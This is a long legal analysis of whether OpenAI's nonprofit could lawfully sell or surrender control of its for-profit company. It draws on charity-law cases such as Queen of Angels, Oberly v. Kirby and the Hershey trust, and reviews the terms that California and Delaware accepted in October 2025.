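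The nonprofit's control of OpenAI can now be valued on its own. Aguilar and Bracy, whose coalition petitioned California in 2025, want OpenAI to tell investors how that control could hurt them. An appraiser could estimate how much more investors would pay for ordinary shares if the nonprofit's control disappeared. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they would pay 10% more. At the $852 billion valuation OpenAI had reached by spring 2026, the shares would gain about $85 billion. If the nonprofit still owned 26%, about $63 billion would go to other shareholders, and the nonprofit could ask for a large part of it. With such an estimate, the nonprofit would at least not give control away by accident.

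The separation is most helpful to those who see control as a means. Before the restructuring, a defender of the 2024 plan could argue that the nonprofit was rich only on paper and had to give up control to get money it could use. Now it can raise money by selling ordinary shares, as far as the market and any limits on sales allow, and keep its say over the board. Selling shares would also reduce the nonprofit's financial losses when it slowed the company down.

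But the nonprofit's ordinary shares help protect its control. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though they can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. While the nonprofit holds 26% of the votes, about nine-tenths of the remaining votes would have to go against it to remove a director. If it sold all its ordinary shares, two-thirds would be enough. The California Attorney General's agreement with OpenAI limits the creation of new shares that vote for directors, but does not make up for votes the nonprofit sells.

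Control may also be valuable to OpenAI's managers. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025, a week after Musk's bid, that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting powers, which could help OpenAI fend off a hostile takeover. Almost all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. Not for Private Gain warns that if most of them are loyal mainly to the company, the power to appoint directors will chiefly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. Someone who wanted to replace OpenAI's leaders could then pay a very high price for the Class N stock, even if the stock was doing little for the charitable purpose.

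## What courts have required when a charity trades its work for money

Even a fair price for the Class N stock would not settle whether the nonprofit may sell it. American charities have often wanted to give up their work in exchange for money, and attorneys general have fought some of them in court. Most of the cases concern hospitals, whose boards typically believed they could do more good by giving them up and spending the money elsewhere. OpenAI proposed something close to this in 2024.

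### A hospital leased out to pay for clinics

Queen of Angels, a Catholic charity, had run a hospital in Los Angeles since 1927. In 1971 its board leased the hospital to W.D.C. Services, a company of "hospital entrepreneurs", for 25 years with options for 20 more. The minimum rent was $800,000 a year at first and $1 million later. The charity planned to spend much of it on free clinics for poor people in other parts of the city.

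California's attorney general objected. The trial court allowed the lease, but the California Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977). The judges assumed that the clinics would be a desirable use of charitable money, but held that this didn't matter because the charity's founding articles committed it mainly to running a hospital. The charity could keep the hospital and its assets, or it could abandon the hospital and pass the assets to the successors named in its articles, starting with a hospital in Santa Barbara, but it "cannot do both".

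The articles let the charity provide medical treatment of every kind and perform "acts of Christian charity", and the judges agreed that this wording allowed it to spend some of its money on clinics. But they concluded from the charity's name, and from clauses on what to do with the hospital's revenue, that it could pursue other activities only if it kept running a hospital. The charity's conduct confirmed this, since it had operated a hospital for 44 years, told tax officials that this was its business, and raised money from the public for it.

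The judges relied on *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, a 1964 California Supreme Court decision about an osteopathic college that had decided to switch to conventional medicine. Although nobody suggested that the new teaching was worse, the court let a lawsuit against the college proceed because the college's articles of incorporation described a college of osteopathy. The open letter Not for Private Gain cites both cases to show that a charity can't justify a new use of its assets by the good it would do.

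The Queen of Angels lease closely resembles OpenAI's 2024 plan, because in both a business would have taken over the charity's main work while the charity spent its income on other good causes. OpenAI named health care, education and science, which are further from its work on AGI than running a clinic is from running a hospital. The decision is therefore a serious obstacle to how OpenAI proposed to use the nonprofit's wealth.

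Queen of Angels is a weaker argument against giving up control as such, because the hospital's articles named an activity, whereas OpenAI's certificate names a result and lists "conducting and/or funding" research as ways of reaching it. If the hospital's stated purpose had been to ensure that sick people in Los Angeles received care, including by operating and/or funding hospitals, the judges would have found it much harder to stop the charity from leasing out its building and paying for care elsewhere.

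### A sale that came before the reason for it

In January 1999, Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre, made an unexpected bid for the buildings of Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital, a specialist teaching hospital founded in 1869. Within about five weeks, the hospital's board voted to sell. In May it accepted $41 million from Sloan Kettering and a property developer, although an appraisal had valued the property at $46 million to $55 million. The board planned to close the hospital and use the money for small diagnostic and treatment centres in poorer parts of the city.

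In 1999, a New York charity needed a court's approval to sell substantially all its assets. (Since 2014 the attorney general has been able to give that approval instead.) Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hospital therefore had to show the court that the terms of its proposed sale were fair and reasonable, and that the sale would promote its purposes. In *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp. v. Spitzer* (1999), Judge Bernard Fried of the New York Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name, found that the hospital had shown neither.

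On the terms, Fried accepted that the board might have valued the buildings correctly. But it had valued nothing else, because its financial adviser had said the hospital was worthless as a working business. Two hospital groups disagreed and made offers that would have kept it open. Continuum offered to cover its losses for five years and invest $15 million if needed, and Lenox Hill promised at least $3 million a year for ten years. The adviser, who stood to earn 1% of the value of any sale, gave the board an incomplete account of these offers.

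Fried objected that the board had settled on a new mission only after noticing how much the buildings would fetch and deciding to "monetize" them. The board commissioned a business plan for the new centres after the state health department asked for one, and told the consultants to support the plan rather than test it. Fried wrote that directors owe a "duty of obedience" to a charity's purposes, so they must first try to preserve its original mission. Turning away from that mission should be "a carefully chosen option of last resort". He accepted that a charity might sometimes properly sell its assets and take up new work.

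The ruling left the hospital free to make a different deal. Healio's *Judge preserves MEETH’s charitable mission* (2000) reported that the hospital would have to consider half a dozen interested parties and choose the offer that best reflected its mission.

Courts in Delaware and California don't have to follow Fried, a New York trial judge, and New York's statute places a burden on the charity that OpenAI might not face elsewhere. But his criticisms would apply to much of what OpenAI did. OpenAI announced a valuation of the nonprofit's financial interest without valuing its control. It explained why investors wanted the change, but not why the charity's purpose required it. In April 2025, it appointed a commission to advise on the nonprofit's charitable work, more than three months after announcing which sectors that work would cover.

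OpenAI also had an alternative to ending the nonprofit's control, since its 2025 restructuring gave investors ordinary shares and let the nonprofit keep the right to appoint the company's directors. The board would therefore have struggled to show in December 2024 that giving up control was a last resort. But unlike the hospital's board, OpenAI did not propose to shut down the work it was giving up.

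The contract for the failed hospital sale promised the developer up to $800,000 for its expenses if the court refused approval. In *64th Assoc., L.L.C. v Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp*, the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, held that a judge must also ask whether such a promise is fair, reasonable and in furtherance of the charity's purpose. OpenAI's investors had far stronger protection, since $6.6 billion of their money would turn into debt if the company did not restructure. The cases differ because the company, not the charity, took that money. Still, a New York judge would probably want to know how such a penalty served the charity before accepting it as a reason to sell.

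### What Oberly v. Kirby decided

The most important precedent is *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), from the Supreme Court of Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated. Critics of the 2024 plan often quote the opinion on the "special duty" of those who run a charity, but the court ruled for the directors and let their exchange stand.

The F.M. Kirby Foundation gave money to a wide range of causes. By 1985, 80% of its assets were in a 15% stake in Alleghany, a holding company that the Kirby family had built up. Federal tax law, which discourages foundations from controlling businesses, required the foundation to cut its stake to 2% by 1986 or pay an extra tax. The foundation swapped its Alleghany shares for American Express shares that Alleghany owned. Fred Kirby ran the foundation and chaired Alleghany, and all four of the foundation's directors held large blocks of Alleghany stock. Delaware's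 attorney general, Charles Oberly, argued that the foundation had got a poor deal.

Oberly wanted the court to apply trust law, which forbids almost all deals in which trustees have a personal interest. The court refused because the foundation's creator, by setting up a corporation, had chosen the more flexible rules of corporate law. Those rules allow such a deal if independent directors approve it or a court finds it fair. Because the foundation had no independent directors, the Kirbys had to prove "entire fairness", meaning an honest process and a fair price.

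The court found that they had. The foundation's lawyer had bargained with Alleghany for more than a month. Alleghany wanted to pay less than the market price, he demanded more, and they settled on the market price. Any other sale would probably have brought in less, because the foundation held so many shares and securities rules made them hard to resell.

The "special duty" language comes from a different part of the judgment, on whether Fred Kirby had acted disloyally by secretly giving his wife and children votes in the foundation and removing his siblings from its board. The court first said that judges may not "second-guess the wisdom of facially valid decisions" by those who run charities. It then added the qualification that critics quote, about the special duty that comes with a charity's limited purpose. Those in charge exceed the charity's legal powers if their actions are "a palpable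 and identifiable threat" to its purpose. The court held that Kirby's conduct posed no such threat.

Not for Private Gain also relies on a footnote in the court's opinion, which says that approval by independent directors does not protect a deal that clearly threatens the charity's purpose. The signatories quote the footnote accurately, but the foundation had no independent directors, so the court did not need to decide the point. The footnote adds that if independent directors had approved the deal, the attorney general, not the board, would have to prove the threat.

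In *Oberly*, the court let a charity trade one set of shares for another because the price and process were fair. The court explained that the foundation was in the "business" of holding investments and giving the profits to charity, so exchanging one portfolio for another of similar value did not substantially affect its purpose. A defender of OpenAI's plan could cite this decision, but OpenAI's nonprofit would have given up the management of a company that was doing the work its purpose concerns, which is very different from changing its investments.

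The foundation also had to sell, and the court's view of the price depended on that. Oberly argued that the foundation should have received part of the $26 million in tax that Alleghany saved through the exchange. The court held that the shares should be valued by their worth to the charity, not the buyer, and that any price above the charity's next best alternative was fair. OpenAI could use this to argue that it owed the nonprofit no share of what investors would gain when the nonprofit's control ended. But no law was forcing OpenAI's nonprofit to sell, so its next best alternative was to keep control. If control greatly advanced the nonprofit's purpose, it could be worth more to the nonprofit than any offer.

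The court rejected Oberly's claim that so large a block of shares deserved a higher price, because size alone adds no value. But it noted that a block large enough to give the buyer control of a company would command a "control premium", which helps those who want payment for control.

### Which directors have a conflict

A Delaware court's choice of standard for OpenAI would depend heavily on whether the directors were independent. The court in *Oberly* defined independence strictly. Fred Kirby and his brother had stayed away when Alleghany's board approved the exchange, but the court held that their absence did not make them disinterested, because they had voted for the exchange as directors of the foundation. It also counted their two sisters as interested, although they had no role at Alleghany beyond owning shares.

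Under that test, Altman could not have voted on the nonprofit's behalf on a deal that gave him shares in the new company. It is less clear whether the other directors in 2024 could have voted, since several had large investments in companies that did business with OpenAI. Those interests were more remote than the Kirbys', and a court might have accepted them.

Almost all the nonprofit's directors now also sit on the board of the public benefit corporation (PBC). If the nonprofit gave up its Class N stock in a deal with the PBC, they would be on both sides, as Fred Kirby was. Unless the few remaining directors could approve the deal on their own, the board would probably have to prove in court that the deal was entirely fair.

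Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, had already named entire fairness as one of the tests for the 2024 plan. For a charity, that test probably covers more than money. The court in *Oberly* reasoned that the exchange "did not jeopardize the charitable goals" of the foundation because it was fair, and said the underlying question was whether the directors had acted consistently with the foundation's purposes.

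### The Hershey injunction

Unlike these charities, the Hershey trust in Pennsylvania tried to sell control of a large company. In 2002 the trust, which funds a school for underprivileged children, put its controlling stake in the chocolate maker Hershey Foods up for sale. Pennsylvania's attorney general sued, and the courts blocked the sale. According to Not for Private Gain, the judges pointed to a "symbiotic relationship" between the trust and the company and found that even a premium for control would be inadequate. They asked how many trusts had a controlling interest in such a large and profitable business.

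The trust needed the company only for its income, which other investments could have provided. If judges doubted even then that cash could replace control, they might doubt it more when the charity's concern is the company's work itself.

The ruling shows that a state can stop a charity from selling control, even at a high price, but it gives little guidance on when a Delaware court would do so. It was a preliminary injunction, which keeps things as they are until a court can decide the case fully and requires less proof than a final judgment. The attorney general was mainly worried about the harm a new owner might do to the town of Hershey and its workers, not about the school's ability to carry out its mission. The charity was also a trust in the strict sense, so the judges were not applying the corporate rules that Delaware uses.

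### Sales that went ahead

Many charities have sold the businesses they were founded to run. Consumer Reports' *White Knights* (2013) examined ten conversions of nonprofit hospitals in California between 1993 and 1998, including Queen of Angels. According to UNLV's *Chapter 9.B.1*, Queen of Angels had merged with Hollywood Presbyterian hospital in 1985, and its original building closed in 1989. It then sold its newer hospital to Tenet, a large commercial chain.

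The charity in the leading case against giving up a hospital eventually gave one up, on different terms from those of 1971. California Healthline's *TENET* reports that the net proceeds were to go to an independent foundation serving the health needs of the same area. Tenet agreed to build a $4 million emergency room and to adapt its services to the community needs found in annual surveys. Earlier in the year, Cardinal Roger Mahony and others had feared that Tenet would not keep up the hospital's charitable work. The judges had said in 1977 that the charity could leave the hospital business if it let go of the assets, and the outcome was close to that.

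Riverside Community Hospital, another of the ten, resembles OpenAI's nonprofit more closely. A 1997 deal left the hospital's parent charity with cash and 25% of a limited liability company, according to Montgomery (2021), a lawyer writing to California's Department of Justice. OpenAI's nonprofit held a similar share of the PBC after its restructuring. The Riverside charity had to amend its articles to meet the attorney general's conditions on how it used assets it had held before the deal.

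California's attorney general has continued to approve such sales, but not automatically. The decision approving the sale of Emanuel Medical Center in Turlock, under a 2013 agreement, covered both the purchase contract and the founding documents of a new health charity. According to Consumer Reports, the attorney general found another proposed hospital conversion to be an "abandonment" of the charity's purpose.

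A South Dakota court reached a similar conclusion. Banner Health, a nonprofit chain, sold seven hospitals and nursing homes that it had acquired there through a merger, and planned to take the money out of the state. The attorney general sought the money but did not try to make Banner keep the hospitals. Consumer Reports' *Keeping the Trust* (2013) says the state's Supreme Court held that the charitable mission must follow the funds, and that the net profits belonged to the community the hospitals had served. Consumer Reports is an advocacy group that favoured strict rules, but even by its account the charity was free to sell.

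Health insurers followed the same pattern. In December 1999, New York's insurance superintendent approved a plan for the insurer Empire to become a for-profit business and transfer its shares and sale proceeds to a new foundation (*Consumers Union of U.S., Inc. v. State*).

Most of these approvals came from regulators, so they don't bind courts, but they do undermine the idea that American law forbids a charity to sell its main operation. They also show that a sale was acceptable when both the operation and the proceeds continued to serve the charity's original purpose. The buyer usually went on treating patients, often under promises about its services, and the money stayed in health care for much the same people.

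OpenAI's nonprofit exists to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. In an equivalent deal, that purpose would survive in the company only if the buyer kept developing AI and accepted binding duties about safety and the public good, beyond a PBC's usual duty to balance its mission against profit. The nonprofit would also have to use the money for work on AGI.

### Trust or corporate rules, Delaware or California

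In *Queen of Angels*, a California court held that a charitable corporation's assets are all held in charitable trust because the corporation has declared its purposes to the public. In *Oberly*, a Delaware court held that charitable corporations are governed by corporate law, not trust law. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and operates in California, so the two rulings seem to conflict in its case.

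The Delaware and California decisions mostly answer different questions. The Delaware court was deciding how strictly to judge directors who had a personal interest in a deal, while the California court was deciding what a charity may do with its property. Delaware also limits how a charity may use its property. The court in *Oberly* said that a gift to a charitable corporation is "to be used for its corporate purposes", quoting an earlier case that began in the Delaware Court of Chancery, where members of the Independence Foundation challenged its grant of 55% of its assets to another charity.

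The court in *Oberly* doubted that trust law would have changed the result. Trustees would have had to prove that the exchange was in the beneficiaries' best interests, and the court thought this was not much different from proving entire fairness. The difference might be larger for OpenAI, because a board could show far more easily that bankers had valued its shares properly than that humanity would be better off if the nonprofit gave up control.

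Courts normally judge directors by the law of the state where the corporation was formed, which for OpenAI's nonprofit is Delaware. But California's attorney general has a statutory duty to ensure that charities comply with their articles and to protect charitable assets. California could therefore try to hold the nonprofit to its Delaware certificate without replacing Delaware's rules for directors.

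The choice of state may matter most for what evidence a judge would consider. As *Not for Private Gain* explains, California courts look at outside evidence if a document's wording could reasonably have the meaning that the evidence supports. Delaware courts do so only if the wording is ambiguous. OpenAI's certificate does not mention control, so a Delaware judge might not look beyond it. A California judge might also consider Altman's testimony to Congress that nonprofit control kept OpenAI to its mission, much as the judges in *Queen of Angels* considered what the hospital had told tax officials.

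Aprill and colleagues note that OpenAI's nonprofit told California's attorney general and the federal tax authorities that its mission was to build AI that benefits humanity. A judge might conclude from those filings that the nonprofit must stay involved in building AI, as Queen of Angels had to stay involved in running a hospital. But OpenAI could cite the same filings to argue that the nonprofit's purpose requires it to raise whatever capital is needed to build that AI.

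### How specific the purpose is

The outcomes in these cases depended less on the price than on how precisely the charity's founders had described its work. The Kirby Foundation could support almost any charitable cause, so it lost nothing by changing its investments. Queen of Angels and the Manhattan hospital had promised to run hospitals, so their boards could not freely move the assets to other work. OpenAI's certificate falls between the two, since it specifies the subject, AGI, but leaves the method fairly open.

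The legal questions a sale raises therefore depend on where the money would go. If the proceeds paid for AGI safety research, the nonprofit probably wouldn't have to ask a court to change its purpose, because of the certificate's wording on funding, but its directors would still have to defend the deal. Critics could reply that the certificate requires the nonprofit to *ensure* a result, and that grants do little to ensure it. But control of OpenAI would also fall short under a strict reading of "ensure", since it doesn't govern what other developers do.

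The nonprofit would probably need permission under the *cy pres* doctrine to spend the money on general work in health care, education and science. Chan Loui and Horwitz, writing in Bloomberg Law, think OpenAI could argue only that its purpose had become impracticable, a ground they call "ill-defined and rarely applied".

A sceptical judge might respond to that argument as Fried did in the Manhattan case. The hospital forecast losses of $3.4 million to $6.4 million for 1999, but he found no proof that it could not carry on, because others were willing to pay for its work. OpenAI had raised tens of billions of dollars with the nonprofit in control. Investors had attached conditions to most of that money, but a court would still want strong evidence before calling the purpose impracticable.

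Even if OpenAI passed that first stage, the new purpose would have to be close to the old one. Grants for AI safety, or independent monitoring of AI companies, would meet that test far better than grants to schools and clinics. But a nonprofit that wanted to do safety or monitoring work might not need *cy pres*.

The nonprofit could also try to avoid the problem by amending its certificate, as it did in 2020, but according to Chan Loui it would still need a court's approval to use its existing assets for the new purpose. Almost all its wealth comes from its existing interest in the company, so a broader purpose clause would free very little of it. California has enforced this kind of limit, as the conditions on the Riverside charity's older assets show.

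### How strong the rule against selling is

These decisions impose several burdens on a sale of control rather than barring it outright, and the facts of the sale determine which burdens apply.

| Situation | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Delaware: independent directors approve a sale | The attorney general must prove a clear threat to the charity's purpose or assets |
| Delaware: directors with a conflict approve a sale | The directors must prove that the process and price were fair |
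| New York: a charity sells substantially all its assets | The charity must satisfy a court or the attorney general that the terms are fair and that the sale promotes its purposes |
| California: a charity abandons its primary purpose | The charity cannot keep the assets, however worthy the new use |
| A charity wants to use existing assets for a new purpose | The charity must show that the old purpose has failed and that the new one is close to it |

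OpenAI's December 2024 plan would probably have failed in court, mainly because OpenAI intended to use the nonprofit's wealth for causes outside its stated purpose. The plan also did not put a price on the nonprofit's control, which would have been a second weakness. A judge could have stopped the plan for either reason without accepting that no price is high enough for that control.

A sale would be much harder to stop if independent directors compared the alternatives, obtained a full price that included payment for control, bound the buyer to safety duties and dedicated the money to AGI. Delaware's attorney general would then have to prove that the sale clearly threatened the charity's purpose. Expert witnesses would disagree about what control achieves and what the money could buy, and because judges may not second-guess the wisdom of a board's decision, the court would have reason to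 let the sale go ahead. Critics who claim that no sum could ever be enough would have to prove it as a question of fact.

If the directors had a conflict of interest, they would carry that burden themselves and would need better evidence than OpenAI gave in its 2024 announcement.

In Delaware, all of this also depends on whether someone sues, whereas a charity in New York must get approval before it sells substantially all its assets. Under *Oberly*, Delaware's attorney general must start the lawsuit, and an attorney general who decides not to challenge a deal "would effectively ratify it". So when OpenAI restructured in 2025, its critics depended on what two state officials would accept.

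## What the attorneys general accepted in October 2025

California and Delaware cleared OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, agreed terms with OpenAI in a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October, and Kathleen Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, issued a statement of no objection the next day. The two documents impose nearly the same conditions, which Not for Private Gain counts as 20 concessions by OpenAI.

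No judge examined the deal, and neither document would bind a court that later had to decide whether a charity may sell control of an AI developer. The memorandum is a contract that the two sides can end only by agreement, and it does not settle anyone's rights in any other transaction or lawsuit. In it, the California Attorney General (2025) promised not to object as long as OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, and reserved all his rights.

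### Whether either official ruled out a sale

Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's announcement explains whether the nonprofit could lawfully sell control. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Jennings had three aims: to put the safety mission ahead of the PBC's financial interests, to keep the nonprofit in control, and to secure fair treatment for the nonprofit, both in money and in access to OpenAI's technology. She hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to help analyse the deal, so she had advice on price, but she still made control a separate aim. This suggests she did not think money alone could replace it. However, keeping control was a negotiating aim rather than a legal conclusion, and her office cited no rule against a sale when it announced the result.

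In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the California Attorney General said more generally that the concessions ensured that "charitable assets are used for their intended purpose". Critics of the 2024 plan had relied on the same principle, but he did not say whether the nonprofit's control of OpenAI was one of those assets. The memorandum's only test of the exchange itself was financial, and for that Bonta relied on OpenAI's assurance that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit.

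One clause lets the nonprofit's board decide whether to give up the Class N stock. A supporter of a future sale might cite it, but it doesn't establish that the decision would be lawful. Other paragraphs require the directors to further the mission and carry out the purpose in the nonprofit's certificate, so a board that sold control would still have to satisfy charity law.

### From managing the company to choosing its directors

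When OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, Not for Private Gain (2025) warned both attorneys general that choosing a company's directors gives much less power than managing the company. A controlling shareholder can elect directors, sometimes remove them, and vote on fundamental transactions. The letter quotes the Delaware Supreme Court's description of such control as "often latent and indirect".

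Firing directors might not help much either. A PBC's directors must balance its mission against shareholders' returns, whoever appointed them. If the nonprofit dismissed a director for favouring profit, the replacement would have the same duty and might feel bound to make the same decision.

The letter therefore asked for a primary duty to the mission in the PBC's certificate of incorporation. It also asked that the nonprofit have enough power to enforce that duty, including the power to fire executives, or that an independent body enforce it instead. The attorneys general obtained part of this.

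| | 2019 structure | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the company | The nonprofit managed it through a company it owned | The PBC's own board manages it |
| Appointing those in charge | The nonprofit | The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors |
| Removing them | The nonprofit | The nonprofit, or a two-thirds vote of shareholders for up to a third of the board in 12 months |
| Safety and security | The nonprofit decided as manager | The nonprofit's committee has a right of approval and can halt a release |
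| Mission ahead of profit | In every decision | Only on safety and security |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No separate right over it |

The strongest part of the settlement is the mission-only duty, which bars the PBC's directors from considering shareholders' financial interests on safety and security issues. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require changes or stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings.

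How much control this leaves depends on what counts as "safety and security", which OpenAI has not publicly explained. The committee's authority comes partly from a board resolution of September 2024 and partly from a contract with the PBC. In September 2026, Not for Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to publish the resolution and the relevant contract terms.

Harvard corporate-law scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, expect the category to be wide. Many AI projects raise safety issues, they point out, which could give the committee a veto over a large share of the PBC's decisions. Not for Private Gain expresses less confidence and criticizes the duty for not explicitly covering lobbying. This gap is serious because a campaign against a safety law could affect how AGI turns out more than the release of any one model.

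The two sources also read the removal rule differently. Not for Private Gain takes it to require two-thirds of all shareholders' votes, so the nonprofit's 26% helps protect the directors it chose. Fried and Reiter read the certificate as requiring two-thirds of the shares that the nonprofit does not hold, so investors with about half of all the shares could remove a director however the nonprofit voted. They still think the rule has "little bite", because the nonprofit can immediately appoint a replacement.

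Nobody disputes that the nonprofit lost its special claim to govern AGI. Microsoft's rights used to exclude AGI, so OpenAI could keep it off the market if that was best for humanity. The new agreement dropped that exclusion, although Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end when AGI is verified or in 2030, whichever comes first. The nonprofit can still object to an AGI system on safety grounds, but it would have to rely on the directors it appointed for questions about who should own a safe system or profit from it. Not for Private Gain calls this "a poignant loss" but accepts that such a right would have been hard to combine with a stock market listing.

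The attorneys general also lost some of their authority over the company, because they can supervise it only through the nonprofit's powers and the terms of the settlement. But in practice they may supervise it more closely than before. Members of the nonprofit's board must be available to meet California officials twice a year, senior PBC staff must be available every quarter, and the PBC must publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission.

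### Whether the nonprofit sold part of its control

OpenAI told California in May 2025 that the restructuring was not a sale. That was formally correct, because no buyer took over the nonprofit's position and the nonprofit kept the stock that lets it choose the directors. But in one transaction, the nonprofit gave up the management of the company, the mission's priority in ordinary business decisions and its claim to govern AGI, and received ordinary shares and a warrant.

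Those shares replaced an older financial claim, so no one can tell which of them, if any, were payment for the lost control. The nonprofit either gave some of its control away or sold some without anyone naming the price. Either is awkward for the attorneys general if control is a charitable asset with a value of its own.

A defender could reply that the nonprofit exchanged some powers for others. It now has a contractual right to use the PBC's research, models and staff without charge, and its board settles any disagreement over what it reasonably needs. It also has a written veto over several major transactions. These rights are useful, but a nonprofit that managed the company could have ordered most of what they provide without them.

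The better argument is that the nonprofit never gave up much. OpenAI had assured California that the nonprofit would "remain in control of the OpenAI enterprise", and Transformer wrote that the result looked largely consistent with the existing arrangement, apart from the near-identical boards. Fried and Reiter go further and find the 2025 structure "very similar" to the 2019 one, apart from the end of the profit caps, because the same group of directors, who choose their own successors, is still in charge.

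They do not think the PBC's duty to balance interests protects investors much. Directors satisfy it if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and reach a decision that some person of sound judgement could approve. Directors could give profit a fifth of the weight and the mission two-fifths, and a court would have little reason to interfere.

This seems to contradict Not for Private Gain, which calls the change "a significant downgrade". But Fried and Reiter are concerned about the risk to investors, so they ask whether directors *may* sacrifice profit, while Not for Private Gain is concerned with whether they *must*. Under the new structure, directors may do so in almost any decision but must do so only on safety and security. That is a real loss for a charity, whose directors are supposed to serve its purpose whether or not they feel inclined to. The similarity Fried and Reiter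 see also depends on the same people sitting on both boards. If the nonprofit appointed outsiders to run the PBC, it would have to influence them through its vetoes and its power to dismiss them.

In November 2025, Not for Private Gain called the settlement a substantial improvement on the 2024 plan but still contrary to the nonprofit's mission, because OpenAI had kept the ability to develop AGI safely but lost some of the guardrails that stopped it from developing AGI unsafely. The PBC adopted the OpenAI Charter, including its stop-and-assist promise. A lawyer in Jennings's office called this a key concession. But the promise is not in the PBC's certificate, and Not for Private Gain says it would have to be there to be legally binding.

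The attorneys general did not state a theory, but the terms they accepted suggest one. They preserved the nonprofit's control where the charitable purpose was most obviously at stake and let much of the rest go. This fits best with the view that control matters as a means to the purpose. They would have had no reason to fight for the committee if they had thought only the nonprofit's equity mattered, and they could not have accepted the deal if they had thought no part of control could be given up at any price. The terms are weak evidence about the law, however, because they came out of a long negotiation in which each side presumably gave up things it wanted.

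### What would stop a later sale

The memorandum protects the nonprofit's control well against everyone except the nonprofit's own board. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell itself or its material assets, change its mission, issue more Class N stock, or amend its certificate in ways that single out that stock for worse treatment. It also needs approval to create most new kinds of shares that vote for directors. Fried and Reiter note that a single Class N share gives the nonprofit a majority of the votes for directors, so the PBC cannot weaken the nonprofit's control by issuing ordinary shares.

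But the nonprofit has control only "so long as" it holds the Class N stock, and the memorandum does not ban it from transferring or surrendering that stock. The restraints on the board are its legal duty to the mission and the prospect that an attorney general will enforce that duty.

The nonprofit must notify California at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change in the PBC's mission, or an amendment that materially reduces the rights of the Class N stock. Selling the Class N stock would presumably count as a change of control, but the memorandum doesn't define that term or mention such a sale. The notice must include all the material facts, and the 21 days don't start until it is complete. California's attorney general can hire experts to review the transaction, and the nonprofit must pay their reasonable costs. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant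 changes in governance.

The attorney general would get notice of a sale but could not veto it. If the board insisted on selling, the attorney general would have to persuade a court to stop it, and 21 days is very little time to prepare such a case. Jennings had taken more than a year to review the restructuring, and Bonta about a year and a half.

Once the nonprofit had given up its Class N shares, its written approval rights would lapse too, because they also last only as long as it holds those shares. The PBC's board and shareholders could then try to remove the mission-only duty from the certificate without the nonprofit's consent. They might not have to notify California either, since the notice requirement applies when the nonprofit *consents* to a change.

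The committee's power over safety might outlast a sale, because the memorandum bases it on a contract, not on the Class N stock. A buyer would probably want to end that contract, and the nonprofit would have to tell California before making material changes to the committee's authority. But the nonprofit's board could sell the right to choose directors and keep the right to block unsafe releases. The nonprofit would then have far more influence than in the outside monitoring role Chan Loui and Horwitz described, though a committee without allies on the PBC's board might struggle to get the information it needed.

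Enforcement then depends on whether the attorneys general are willing to sue. Not for Private Gain quotes Jennings as saying her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". Fried and Reiter say that either office may lack the will, the means or the political influence to make OpenAI's directors put the mission first. The officials' record supports both views, since they forced OpenAI to drop its first plan but also accepted a deal that reduced the nonprofit's control.

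### The stock market listing

The day OpenAI completed the restructuring, Altman called a stock market listing "the most likely path" for the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a listing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates share sales. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that the company had not chosen a date and said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". Altman later ruled out a listing in 2026.

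A listing would not by itself end the nonprofit's control, because the public could buy ordinary shares while the nonprofit kept the Class N stock. If OpenAI did not change that stock's rights, it might not even have to give California the 21-day notice. The danger is that new investors, or the banks selling them the shares, will ask for weaker nonprofit control when OpenAI badly needs their money. Investors' demands helped produce the 2024 plan.

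By September 2026 the PBC had not amended its certificate and the nonprofit still held its Class N stock, according to Not for Private Gain. The group wanted OpenAI to confirm, in its first annual report on the mission, that the nonprofit's power over directors and the committee's contractual rights would both continue after a listing. It also calculated that the nonprofit's ordinary stake might already have fallen from 26% to about 22%, if all the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026 came from new shares. A listing would probably shrink the stake again. The nonprofit would then have the same power over the board, but a smaller share of the profits or losses from using it.

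A listing would also make it easier for shareholders to sue. As Fried and Reiter explain, while the PBC is private, only shareholders who hold at least 2% of it can sue over how its directors balance profit against the mission. Delaware sets a lower threshold for listed companies. Such lawsuits would rarely succeed, but the threat could still make directors more cautious about putting the mission first in ordinary business decisions.

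EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition that had petitioned California in 2025, took its concerns to the SEC. In July 2026, Aguilar and Bracy wrote that OpenAI would be the first charity of its kind to take a company it controls public. They wanted the agency to pause the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI fully disclosed the risks of its governance. They were particularly worried because the SEC had proposed lighter disclosure rules for large listings. They also reported that Bonta's office, responding to a public records request, had confirmed that it was still investigating OpenAI.

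The coalition has also gone back to Bonta. In a letter described by the Economic Security Project, it asks him to have outsiders value the nonprofit's assets before the listing and to check whether the nonprofit's governance protects it from conflicts of interest.

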